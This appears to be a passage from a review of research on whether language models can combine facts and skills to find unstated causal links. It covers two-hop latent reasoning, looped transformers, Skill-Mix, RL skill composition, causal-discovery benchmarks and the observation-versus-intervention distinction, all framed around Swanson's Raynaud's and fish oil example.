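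### When the facts did join

The results for real facts are very different. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions about real people and places. It knew both facts needed for 1,029 of the questions, and answered 609 of those (59%) correctly. Either the model can combine facts it learned in its original training, or it had already seen many of the answers.

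Balesni and colleagues separated these explanations by making only the first fact fictional. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to retrieve by itself the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. Because no text connects him with Nadia, the model could not have used a shortcut to reach the answer.

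Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing any steps. If knowing both facts had been enough, it would have scored about 65%, so it joined roughly three in ten of the pairs where it knew both facts. This shows that latent composition is possible. The researchers were surprised that one real fact made such a difference and did not explain it.

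Llama 3 also answered some questions about wholly invented trios when both facts always appeared in the same training document. But a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to expect Showing after Russ without using Hay. People who put two facts in one document have usually already seen that they are related, as Balesni and colleagues point out, but nobody had put the facts linking fish oil and Raynaud's in one document.

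A related effect appears when developers pack several documents into one training sequence, which they often do to save computing time. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models on Wikipedia articles either singly or in groups. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions rose from 62% to 76% with two articles per sequence. The models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so their reasoning was only partly latent, despite the paper's title. The researchers also grouped the articles using the question set's own lists of which articles went with each question, and someone assembling the literature of 1985 had no such list.

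### Facts in the wrong layers

One proposed cause is that the facts can be stored in the wrong order in a transformer's layers. The signal for each token passes through the layers once, from first to last, and earlier research suggests that the network stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose that Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. The network then identifies the spouse as Hay only after the signal has passed the layer that holds her birthplace.

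The order in which the layers store the facts cannot fully explain scores of zero. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would happen to be in the right order, and the models would get at least half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea directly by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into the next 12, holding the rest of the network fixed each time. The model still did hardly better than chance.

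They then tried rewarding the network for representing Hay internally, at layer 10 of 32, whenever it processed "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the couples in the training questions but not for new couples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the network did represent the right spouse for a new couple.

Small models can learn to combine facts without writing the steps if they see enough examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". The training text stated each fact individually and included a sample of questions that combined several facts, each followed only by its answer. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, which combine two facts, the models answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Three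 hops took 200,000 questions. For four hops, accuracy was 6% after a million questions and 100% after two million.

Most of this growth comes from the number of ways to combine relations. Twenty relations make 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Teaching the shorter questions first also reduced the number of questions needed, but that number still grew with each hop.

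In the successful models, earlier bridges appeared in shallower layers. Yao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a transformer working this way needs more layers for each extra hop. So the order of the layers matters, even though correcting it was not enough to help Llama 3.

Models trained on ordinary text recall facts less strictly in order. Liu and colleagues took the internal state at a given word and layer, inserted it into a different prompt, and looked at which names the model then produced. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could read the final answer from the question's last word at layer 4.2 on average. They could read the first bridge, the answer to the first hop, only at layer 5.6, from the word for the person or thing the question starts from. On two-hop questions, they did not find the final answer appearing before the bridge. They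 think the model recalls many related facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and then picks among them. The model may therefore answer a four-hop question correctly without taking four steps. Their explanation also suggests that latent reasoning works best when the two ends of the chain already have some association in the weights, which is least likely for a connection that nobody has made.

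### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues suspected a different cause. The network must produce the name "Hay" in the first fact but reads it in the second. The internal state that leads the network to write "Hay" may not resemble its state after reading "Hay", and only the state after reading would bring up Hay's birthplace.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found something close to this in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. The training data contained all 40,000 facts about an artificial world, plus 273,600 two-hop examples built from 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

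The model first memorised the examples and then, after much more training, learned to answer new two-hop questions about the 38,000 facts. Later it also learned to answer questions whose first hop came from the 2,000. It never learned to answer questions whose second hop came from the 2,000, although it could state each of those facts correctly.

The researchers attribute this to what the upper layers were trained to do. When the model answers a single question about where Hay was born, its lower layers retrieve her birthplace, Showing, from her name, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify Hay, and the upper layers have to retrieve her birthplace. If her birthplace was never the second hop of a training example, the upper layers were never trained to retrieve it.

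Two checks support the explanation. The researchers copied the internal state for a bridge from one question into another that needed the same bridge. As training went on, the model increasingly gave the right answer after this swap, so the first hop was working. They also found that a simple linear formula could almost perfectly reproduce what the upper layers do with single facts, but not what they do in two-hop questions. When they trained the upper layers further to look up the 2,000 facts from internal states, the model did substantially better on the questions it had been failing.

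This fits the zero scores for Russ and the other test couples, whose facts had never been part of a two-hop example. It may also explain why Scala was easier. Ordinary text mentions a well-known language in many roles, so training may have taught the network to go from Scala to a further fact, though nobody has tested that.

If large models work in the same way, a model trained on text from before 1986 could have linked Raynaud's to fish oil without writing the steps only if that text already used fish oil's effect on blood as the second step in other arguments. Well-known facts would often meet that condition, but a finding in one neglected article, like Vosgerau's on magnesium, probably would not.

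### Running the layers twice

One remedy is a *looped* transformer, which sends the signal through the same layers a second time. On the second pass, the network can look up Hay's birthplace in the layers that already hold it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one that answered 97% of the questions whose second hop came from the 2,000 isolated facts, and 84% of those where both hops did. On ordinary-language questions built from a database of real-world facts, the scores were 79% and 66%. A Llama-style network did somewhat worse.

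Zhang and Chen reported in November 2026, in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, that looping alone did not work in their artificial world, where the plain looped model correctly answered at most 1.2% of the held-out questions. Their test was harder than the August study's, because the people in those questions had never been a bridge in any training example. In the August study, nearly all of them would have been bridges in examples that used other facts. Zhang and Chen also used fewer two-hop examples, two to four for each fact, compared with about seven in the August study and seven to thirteen in earlier successes with looping.

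They got further with a design called Baton. After the first pass, it takes the network's best guess at the bridge and gives the second pass that word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word when the network reads it. Two of the three versions answered almost all the held-out questions. When the researchers passed on the raw internal state instead, accuracy fell to 3% or less, although the network still identified the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time. This failure, which they had predicted, is strong evidence for the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected, at least in small models.

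A written chain of thought does the same thing as Baton. When a model writes "Hay", the word goes back into the first layer as input. That would explain why a model can easily answer a question in two written steps but can't answer it in a single unwritten step.

But Zhang and Chen got those near-perfect results by training Baton only on the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as ordinary language models do, one of the two successful versions failed completely. The other rose to an average of 78% and then fell to 49%, with final scores from 14% to 86% depending on the random starting point. It could still recall both facts and usually find the bridge, but it could no longer reliably make the second hop. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to training on the other words in two-hop sentences, but could not say why it happens. These were tiny models trained on a single type of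 sentence, so the decline may not occur in larger ones.

### When the prompt contains the facts

Some two-hop tests put both facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a test like this, with ten unrelated trios added as distractions, and the model answered some of the questions without writing out the steps.

Other models have failed to join two facts even when both were in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models a seven-sentence prompt that listed three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the years would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and smaller ones stayed close to guessing. With 500 tokens of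 unrelated text mixed in, the larger models lost most of their advantage. The same models could find a directly stated birth year in that much text at least 99.5% of the time, so their errors came from the step linking one person to the other.

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models could follow one chain of two premises, but when the prompt also contained an irrelevant chain, they picked between the two chains' endings at random. A very small amount of fine-tuning fixed this. Both studies used *base models*, which have had next-token training but none of the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

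Since this failure can be corrected, it looks more like a lack of training than a permanent limit. The same correction does not work for facts stored in the weights, where 450 worked examples did not help GPT-4o with the remaining couples.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. Balesni and colleagues also compared leading models of the time on questions about real people and places. Writing out the steps still helped, but it seemed to help less as models grew. That may be partly because larger models had memorised more answers.

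### A city that no document names

In all these tests, the training text contains every fact needed for the answer. Scientists often have to work out something that no text contains, such as an unknown cause behind many scattered observations.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name. Suppose the hidden city is Paris. One document might put it about 350 kilometres from London, which fits both Paris and Amsterdam. Another might put it nearly 900 kilometres from Berlin, which rules out Amsterdam. The documents contain no chain of facts leading from the code name to Paris. Each one only narrows the possibilities, and the model has to find the one city that fits them all.

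After this training, the models could name the city without writing any steps, and could combine this fact with other things they knew. Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability, which they call *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, across five tasks. In some cases, models succeeded after training on examples but failed when the same kind of examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

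Models can do this yet fail to work out where Russ's spouse was born, probably because of what training rewards. Treating the code name as another name for Paris helps a network predict every distance better, so each document pushes it towards the hidden fact. Connecting Russ with Showing does not help it predict either the document about the marriage or the one about the birthplace. This explanation is a guess, since Treutlein and colleagues left the mechanism to later research.

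Other studies found related abilities. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues later showed that models can describe the behaviour they are trained to display, although the training examples only demonstrate it. *Abduction* in the title means reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that would explain them, using facts learned earlier. Work before Betley's had found that models absorb more from sources whose claims agree with the rest of the training text than from sources it contradicts.

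This kind of hidden fact is closer to an unstated link than to a composed one, because chaining facts together would not produce it. If many puzzling findings in a literature had one common cause, a model trained on them might learn to represent that cause because it improved the model's predictions. But the model already had a representation of Paris and only had to match a new label to it. Arriving at a mechanism that nobody had described would be much harder. The fine-tuning data also consisted of clean measurements that were all relevant to the question, and the model was then asked that question directly.

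### Connections that nobody asks for

Patel had hoped that a model would find a connection by itself. A model doesn't write out intermediate steps during next-token training, so any connection it makes then must be a change in its weights. The hidden-city result shows that this can happen when the missing fact makes the training text easier to predict. Swanson's link would not have made the text easier to predict.

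The model has another chance to join the two facts when it is later asked about Raynaud's. It might do so without writing the steps, which is most likely if both facts are well known and appear in many combinations in the training text. Otherwise it has to search in writing, by listing what is unusual about the patients' blood and then asking what changes each of those things. It can then recall each fact in turn, and the difficulty is choosing which steps to take. In the small world used by Yao and colleagues, someone who started from one person and tried every relation would have 400 two-hop paths to check and 160,000 four-hop ones. Medicine has far more paths, and most of them don't lead to a useful link.

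A question about Raynaud's alone still gives the model a place to start searching. If nobody asks about Raynaud's or fish oil, a model whose weights don't already link the two won't search for the link unless a person or program has it go through possible pairs and check the results.

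## Combining skills in ways the training text is unlikely to contain

Swanson needed skills as well as facts to link Raynaud's to fish oil. He had to search an index, follow a chain of effects and notice that nobody had drawn the conclusion, and no textbook had shown him how to combine these skills. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to solve a new problem by combining separately learned parts in a way that never came up in training. Researchers usually test it with parts that are easy to list, such as words, writing techniques and types of maths problem.

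### Learning to jump twice

Someone who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simplified English, and the network has to translate each one into a list of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

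After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Lake and Baroni then removed every training command that combined "jump" with another word. The networks still saw "jump" alone, along with all the commands for walking, running and looking. The best network got only 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right.

The networks scored 90.3% in the same experiment with "turn left". Their training included that command only on its own, but it also included the action in commands such as "walk left". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training set raised the score on the remaining ones to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found something similar with two-hop questions, where a fact worked as the second hop only if it had been a second hop in training.

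These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) soon reported a design that did substantially better. But the 99.8% result is still a useful warning, because the same type of network could not interpret "jump twice".

### Five skills and a topic

Lake and Baroni could choose what to leave out of the training set, but researchers testing a finished chatbot can't. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) therefore asked models to combine skills in ways that were unlikely to be in any training text. They listed 101 language skills that appear in Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picks *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a text on that topic that shows all the skills in at most *k*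 − 1 sentences.

For one prompt, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. It wrote as a duellist who boasts that he is as sure to win as an object is to fall, that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and that he could lose only because of uneven ground. GPT-4 used four sentences instead of the three requested, but corrected this when asked to check. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

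The number of ways to choose five skills from 100 is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520. Pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. This suggests, but does not prove, that a model that succeeds on random combinations has not seen most of them before.

That doesn't follow from the count alone. Yu and colleagues put the size of RedPajama, an open collection of training text, at up to 50 billion sentences, which is more than six for every combination. The argument also needs the skills and topics to be rare. After removing the 17 most common skills, the researchers estimated that a skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages on average, and a topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages that show *k* particular skills on a particular topic is at most

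0.0144^*k* × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

The table compares this number with how often GPT-4 got full marks. The strict version leaves out common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text names it.

| Skills requested | GPT-4, original version | GPT-4, strict version | Matching training passages per combination, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 5 |
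| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

The training text can cover at most 7% of the five-skill combinations, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes must have been new combinations. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

The estimate assumes that the skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Skills often cluster in real texts. A satirical column might use five of these at once, so passages with many skills may be more common than the formula predicts.

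The samples were also small. Each score started from 100 random combinations, and the strict version seems to use only those without a common skill. That would leave about 40 combinations at five skills, so 12% would be about five successes, and the difference from 7% could be due to chance. The result for six skills is more reliable. It probably rests on about three successes, but under the same assumptions even one would almost certainly be new.

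With so few successes, a couple of grading mistakes could change the result, and GPT-4 graded its own work. It gave a point for each skill and three more for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. It graded each text three times, and the best of three texts counted. A second grader, Llama 2, gave higher scores but also favoured models from its own family. When five language researchers graded some answers, their scores differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's. This suggests that GPT-4 is a reasonable grader, but also that people disagree about what counts as a good red herring.

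A new combination of five skills may also be only slightly new, because according to the table, any four of them may already appear together on the same topic about five times. The model might then only have to add the fifth. GPT-4's strict score drops from 48% to 12% at the point where matching passages become rare. This may be a coincidence, since the original version shows no such sudden drop, but we would expect it if familiar combinations were helping.

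Still, GPT-4 probably wrote at least some combinations that were not in its training text. This is weak evidence that it can find causal links, because a writer can make up whatever duel the skills require. A model can just as easily write a fluent sentence claiming that a random substance treats a random disease. The claim would probably be new, since nobody has written about most such pairs, but probably also false. The Skill-Mix prompt also names and defines every skill to be combined, so the model doesn't have to choose them.

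### Multiplying effects along a path

Researchers can at least check a causal combination against a correct answer. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers about single causal links agree with their answers about whole chains.

They used the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, which is the probability that an effect would happen if its cause were present and would not happen if its cause were absent. If the cause never prevents the effect and no hidden factor influences both, this equals how much the cause raises the probability of the effect.

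If the arrows in the earlier three-variable example are causal, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9, a difference of 0.7. Changing B from 0 to 1 raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.8, also a difference of 0.7. Maasch and colleagues proved that these differences multiply along a path, as long as every route from the first variable to the last goes through the middle one. The effect of A on C is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which matches the difference between the 0.73 and 0.24 calculated earlier for C.

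The researchers built a causal network into a maths word problem and asked models what happens and what would have happened otherwise. They calculated probabilities from the answers and compared them with the true values and with each other. A model can pass either comparison and fail the other. For example, if a model's answers give 0.6 for each of two links and 0.36 for the whole chain, they are consistent because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but they are still wrong if the true values are different.

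Errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for all seven Llama, Phi and GPT models tested except OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. o1 also performed best in *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which used related measures on 50 arithmetic problems. GPT-4 ranked near the bottom in that study, with GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-weight Llama models.

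So models from 2024 already differed widely in how well they combined causal effects, and the growing errors were not a limit of language models in general. But the word problem tells the model what affects what. A model that passes could probably work out how much fish oil helps with Raynaud's if someone gave it the links and the size of each, but it would not have had to find the links itself.

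### Sweeping the floor with a wig

Some problems require noticing that a familiar object has a useful property that people don't normally use. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) described a test in which people and models have to choose an object to do a job without the usual tool. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with the compass, but the teapot would work because they could trace around its base.

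In the 2023 study, *Imitation versus Innovation*, adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%, according to *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025). *Imitation versus Innovation* suggests that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's score was closer to the children's than the children's was to the adults', and people don't usually take the children's lower score to mean that children can't innovate.

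They wrote 20 new questions, each offering four substitutes for a missing tool: two objects associated with the tool, one irrelevant object, and one that isn't associated with the tool but would work. Someone without a broom could choose laundry detergent or a bucket (both associated with brooms), a vase (irrelevant) or a wig (which would work). For someone who needs to carry water without a glass, a swimming cap is more useful than a plate or a fork.

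When asked to assess each object before choosing, GPT-3.5 never picked the wig and GPT-4o always did. GPT-3.5 rejected the wig as a hair accessory, while GPT-4o compared the wig's strands to bristles. On the water question, GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap keeps water out but did not infer that an upside-down cap would hold water.

In a second experiment, with four objects and the models instructed to assess each one first, people got 88.2% right, GPT-4o 86.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.0%. The older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet got 52.3% and 55.0%. With nine objects and without that instruction, people got 79.1%, GPT-4o 71.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.3%. Guessing among nine objects would get about 11%.

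This is closer to Patel's question than Skill-Mix is, because an answer has to work in the physical world. It is also a small example of method transfer, since the model applies what it knows about wigs to a cleaning problem. But some of the answers were probably in the training text. In one question, the task is to take a hot cake out of an oven without mitts, and the answer is to use a beach towel. People often use towels for this, so a model could have recalled it.

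Longer lists made the task harder for everyone, and a scientist has far more than nine options to choose from. The models also failed a question about cutting a cucumber into cubes, where the right object was a ruler because it is thin and hard enough. Both GPT models usually chose the peeler, rejecting the ruler as not sharp enough, while 80% of people chose the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling the objects.

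### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new combinations

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own answers, so the model could in principle come across a combination of skills that no text contains. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems to test whether models can combine skills in new ways. It distinguishes three ways of going beyond the training problems, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Exploratory* generalisation means using a known method on a harder problem of the same type, such as counting the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an octagon. *Compositional* generalisation means combining skills learned separately, and the problems require merging them, not just using one after the other. *Transformative* generalisation means replacing a familiar method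 that no longer works with a different one.

In one compositional test, the model must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. In training, it has found common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, but never common divisors of polynomials. The two expressions factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. This is also a simple case of method transfer, because an idea from whole-number arithmetic works in algebra.

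In one transformative test, the model must solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. In training, it learned to list the fractions that could be solutions and try each one, but none of them works here. Substituting x = t − 2/t instead reduces the equation to t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4.

Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems for each setting. The model often improved a lot on exploratory problems. In logic puzzles, its accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on problems as hard as those in training and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points.

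The model often scored more than 69% on each skill separately but improved little or not at all on problems that required combining them. It made no progress on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. Its scores on the two best pairs of skills rose by 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one or both skills with a similar one reduced or removed the gain.

On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some easy versions of the problem. In another setting, which involved the rank of matrices, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% after, apparently because training had reinforced the wrong approach.

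*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 conference paper by Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues, supports the optimistic view. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), it showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose basic skills it already has. The title refers to applying one operation to the result of another. If g adds three and f doubles, f(g(x)) adds three to x and then doubles the result.

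*Composition-RL* (2026) supports this with maths problems. The researchers joined existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. They trained some models on these two-part problems and others on the original single ones, then tested both groups on three-part problems. Training on two-part problems raised average accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, from 46% to 74% with 8 billion, from 70% to 80% with 14 billion, and from 58% to 78% with 30 billion.

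These results are consistent with OMEGA's. OMEGA never rewarded the model for combining skills, while *Composition-RL* rewarded two-part combinations and tested the model on three-part ones. The problems also differ, because in *Composition-RL* the model solves one problem and uses the answer in the next, as in a causal chain, while in OMEGA it has to recognize that a method from one problem applies inside another.

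*Select and Improve* conflicts with the optimistic view, as the paper acknowledges. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite number system, with some calculations running forwards from input to output and others backwards. Before reinforcement learning, all the models could do the separate calculations, and some had also seen worked examples of two-part chains. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train all the models on chains of three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, and the others did not improve.

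One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gets right. A model that never completes a chain gets the same score every time, so it learns nothing from trying. Both results could be right if Yuan and colleagues' models could already complete a few chains, by luck or from earlier training. *Select and Improve* claims only that its own setting required some composed examples.

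Training on combinations of skills may help with some combinations more than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They classified solutions by structure. For example, (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) is balanced, because it joins two separate calculations, while 3 + 5 × (7 − 2) is "right-heavy", because it must be worked out from right to left.

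After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than in training and with structures they had never used. But they learned balanced structures first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones, even when both had the same number of levels. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so in a right-heavy solution it must commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest. Swanson faced a similar problem, since viscous blood was worth pursuing only if something further along the chain could thin the blood.

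*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. It recommends training on multi-step problems whose answers can be checked. A program can generate thousands of these problems in mathematics. In medicine, they would have to use combined causal links that someone has already tested, and a model may remember the well-known ones instead of working them out.

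## Telling cause from correlation, and what experiments add

In the *cause-effect pairs* test, it is also hard to tell whether a model remembers a causal link or works it out. The model reads the names of two variables, such as altitude and air temperature, and has to say which one causes the other. Mountain villages are cold because they are high up, and heating a village would not lower its altitude.

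Researchers originally collected about a hundred pairs of variables, in which one causes the other, to test statistical programs. The programs receive the measurements, such as the altitude and temperature of many weather stations, but not the variables' names, and have to infer from the shape of the data which variable is the cause. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the names. GPT-4 got about 97% of the pairs right, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

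Kıcıman and colleagues also checked for leakage by showing the model part of an entry from the published collection and asking it to fill in the rest. GPT-4 could reproduce much of the collection. It may not have relied on those entries to answer the causal questions, since plenty of other texts explain why mountains are cold, but either way it was recalling the links it gave.

### The causal parrots argument

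*Causal Parrots*, published the same year by Zečević and colleagues, argues that a model can answer such a test correctly without any causal reasoning. Many texts state that temperature falls with altitude, and a model trained to predict text learns the correlation between these words. The sentences describe a true cause because the people who wrote them knew it. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) describes the charge that models recite such facts instead of inferring anything.

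The argument describes recalled links well, though most people also know about altitude and temperature from school, not from experiments. It is a weaker objection to composed links, because a model that chains two true causal claims it has memorized can produce a causal claim that no text contains, whether or not it "understands" causation. The argument matters most for unstated links, because there the model has no written claims to recite.

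Roy and Parbhoo cite two findings that fit the argument. Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote causal questions about news too recent to be in the models' training text, and even the best models did significantly worse on them. Other researchers found that models judge causes in a story partly by the order of events. This is reasonable, since causes come before effects, but many earlier events don't cause the later ones.

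Newer models do very well when a question agrees with what they have learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 could tell if one event causes another, given a statement to take into account. When the statement repeated common knowledge, such as that excessive rain causes flooding, the models answered 90% to 100% of the questions correctly.

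When the statement added an invented link, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. In one example, excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, and the model has to determine whether excessive rain improves his health. When the statement contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. A model might be told that excessive rain makes deserts expand and have to determine whether it helps cacti grow.

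Some of these mistakes are understandable, because a person might also hesitate to say that rain is good for Timmy. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on invented links to about 90%, but hardly helped with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suspect that the later training that turns a model into a chatbot contributes to the problem, because it rewards agreement with established facts. They also trained small transformers from scratch without this step, and concluded that fine-tuning often damages a model's stored facts while teaching it little about the new task.

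This weakness matters for discovery because a chemist with a surprising result wants a model to treat the result as true and combine it with the model's other knowledge. The models in this study often reverted to their prior assumptions.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose a woman with Raynaud's keeps a diary for 1,000 days. She records whether she wore a scarf (A), whether the weather was cold (B) and whether she had an attack (C). Cold weather makes her wear a scarf and also causes attacks. The scarf has no effect on the attacks.

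| Weather | Days with a scarf | Attacks on those days | Days without a scarf | Attacks on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 450 | 360 | 100 | 80 |
| Mild | 50 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All days | 500 | 365 | 500 | 120 |

She had attacks on 73% of the days when she wore a scarf and on 24% of the days when she didn't. Throwing the scarf away wouldn't reduce her attacks, though the bottom row alone might suggest it would. If she never wore it, the weather would stay the same, and she would still have attacks on 80% of the 550 cold days and 10% of the 450 mild ones, or 485 days out of 1,000. The total would be the same if she wore it every day.

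Statisticians write P(C|A) for the probability of C when someone observes A, and P(C|do(A)) for the probability of C when someone intervenes to make A happen. In the diary, the first is 0.73 and the second is 0.485:

P(C|do(A)) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B) = 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485

The calculation uses 55%, the share of cold days among all days, rather than 90%, the share among days with a scarf, because deciding to wear a scarf doesn't make the weather colder. So anyone who knows that cold weather is the only thing connecting scarves and attacks can work out the effect of an intervention from the diary, without an experiment.

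You can't tell this from the diary alone. Each combination of the three variables is as common in the diary as it was in the earlier example, where A influenced B and B influenced C. If the columns were labelled only A, B and C, nobody could tell from the numbers whether B causes A or A causes B.

More days of records would not help either. When A causes B and B causes C, the probability of any combination of values is P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B). When B causes both A and C, it is P(B) P(A|B) P(C|B). In both formulas, the first two factors multiply to the probability of that combination of A and B, and the third factor is the same. Any set of records that fits one causal graph therefore fits the other equally well. Researchers call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. A third graph, in which C causes B and B causes A, is equivalent to both.

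| Causal graph | C when A happens to be 1 | C when someone sets A to 1 | C when someone sets A to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| A ← B → C | 0.73 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.73 | 0.485 | 0.485 |

Changing A shows whether A → B → C is right. Changing B then separates the other two graphs, because C responds if B is the common cause but not if C comes first. Two experiments are therefore enough to tell the three graphs apart, which diary records alone can't do, however many there are.

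Observation alone can sometimes show the direction of cause. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, but across all cars the two are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, however, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. If no hidden cause is involved, only a common effect produces this pattern, so we can infer that the battery and the tank affect whether the car starts, rather than the reverse.

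Anyone reading the diary would already know that scarves don't cause cold weather. That knowledge comes from outside the diary, and language models have a great deal of knowledge like it. This explains how GPT-4 could do better with variables' names than statistical programs did with measurements. A model can also help researchers choose between graphs that fit their data equally well, as long as the variables are familiar. For a newly discovered protein, the model may have no relevant knowledge.

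### A claimed mathematical limit

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this outside knowledge in a benchmark called Corr2Cause. Each problem describes up to six variables, named only by letters, and lists which of them correlate and which are independent once others are known. The model must judge a claim, such as that A and B have a common effect. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description.

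GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 on this test. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the true claims without accepting many false ones. A fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion weights reached 92.0. But according to Roy and Parbhoo, fine-tuned models fail when only the variable names change.

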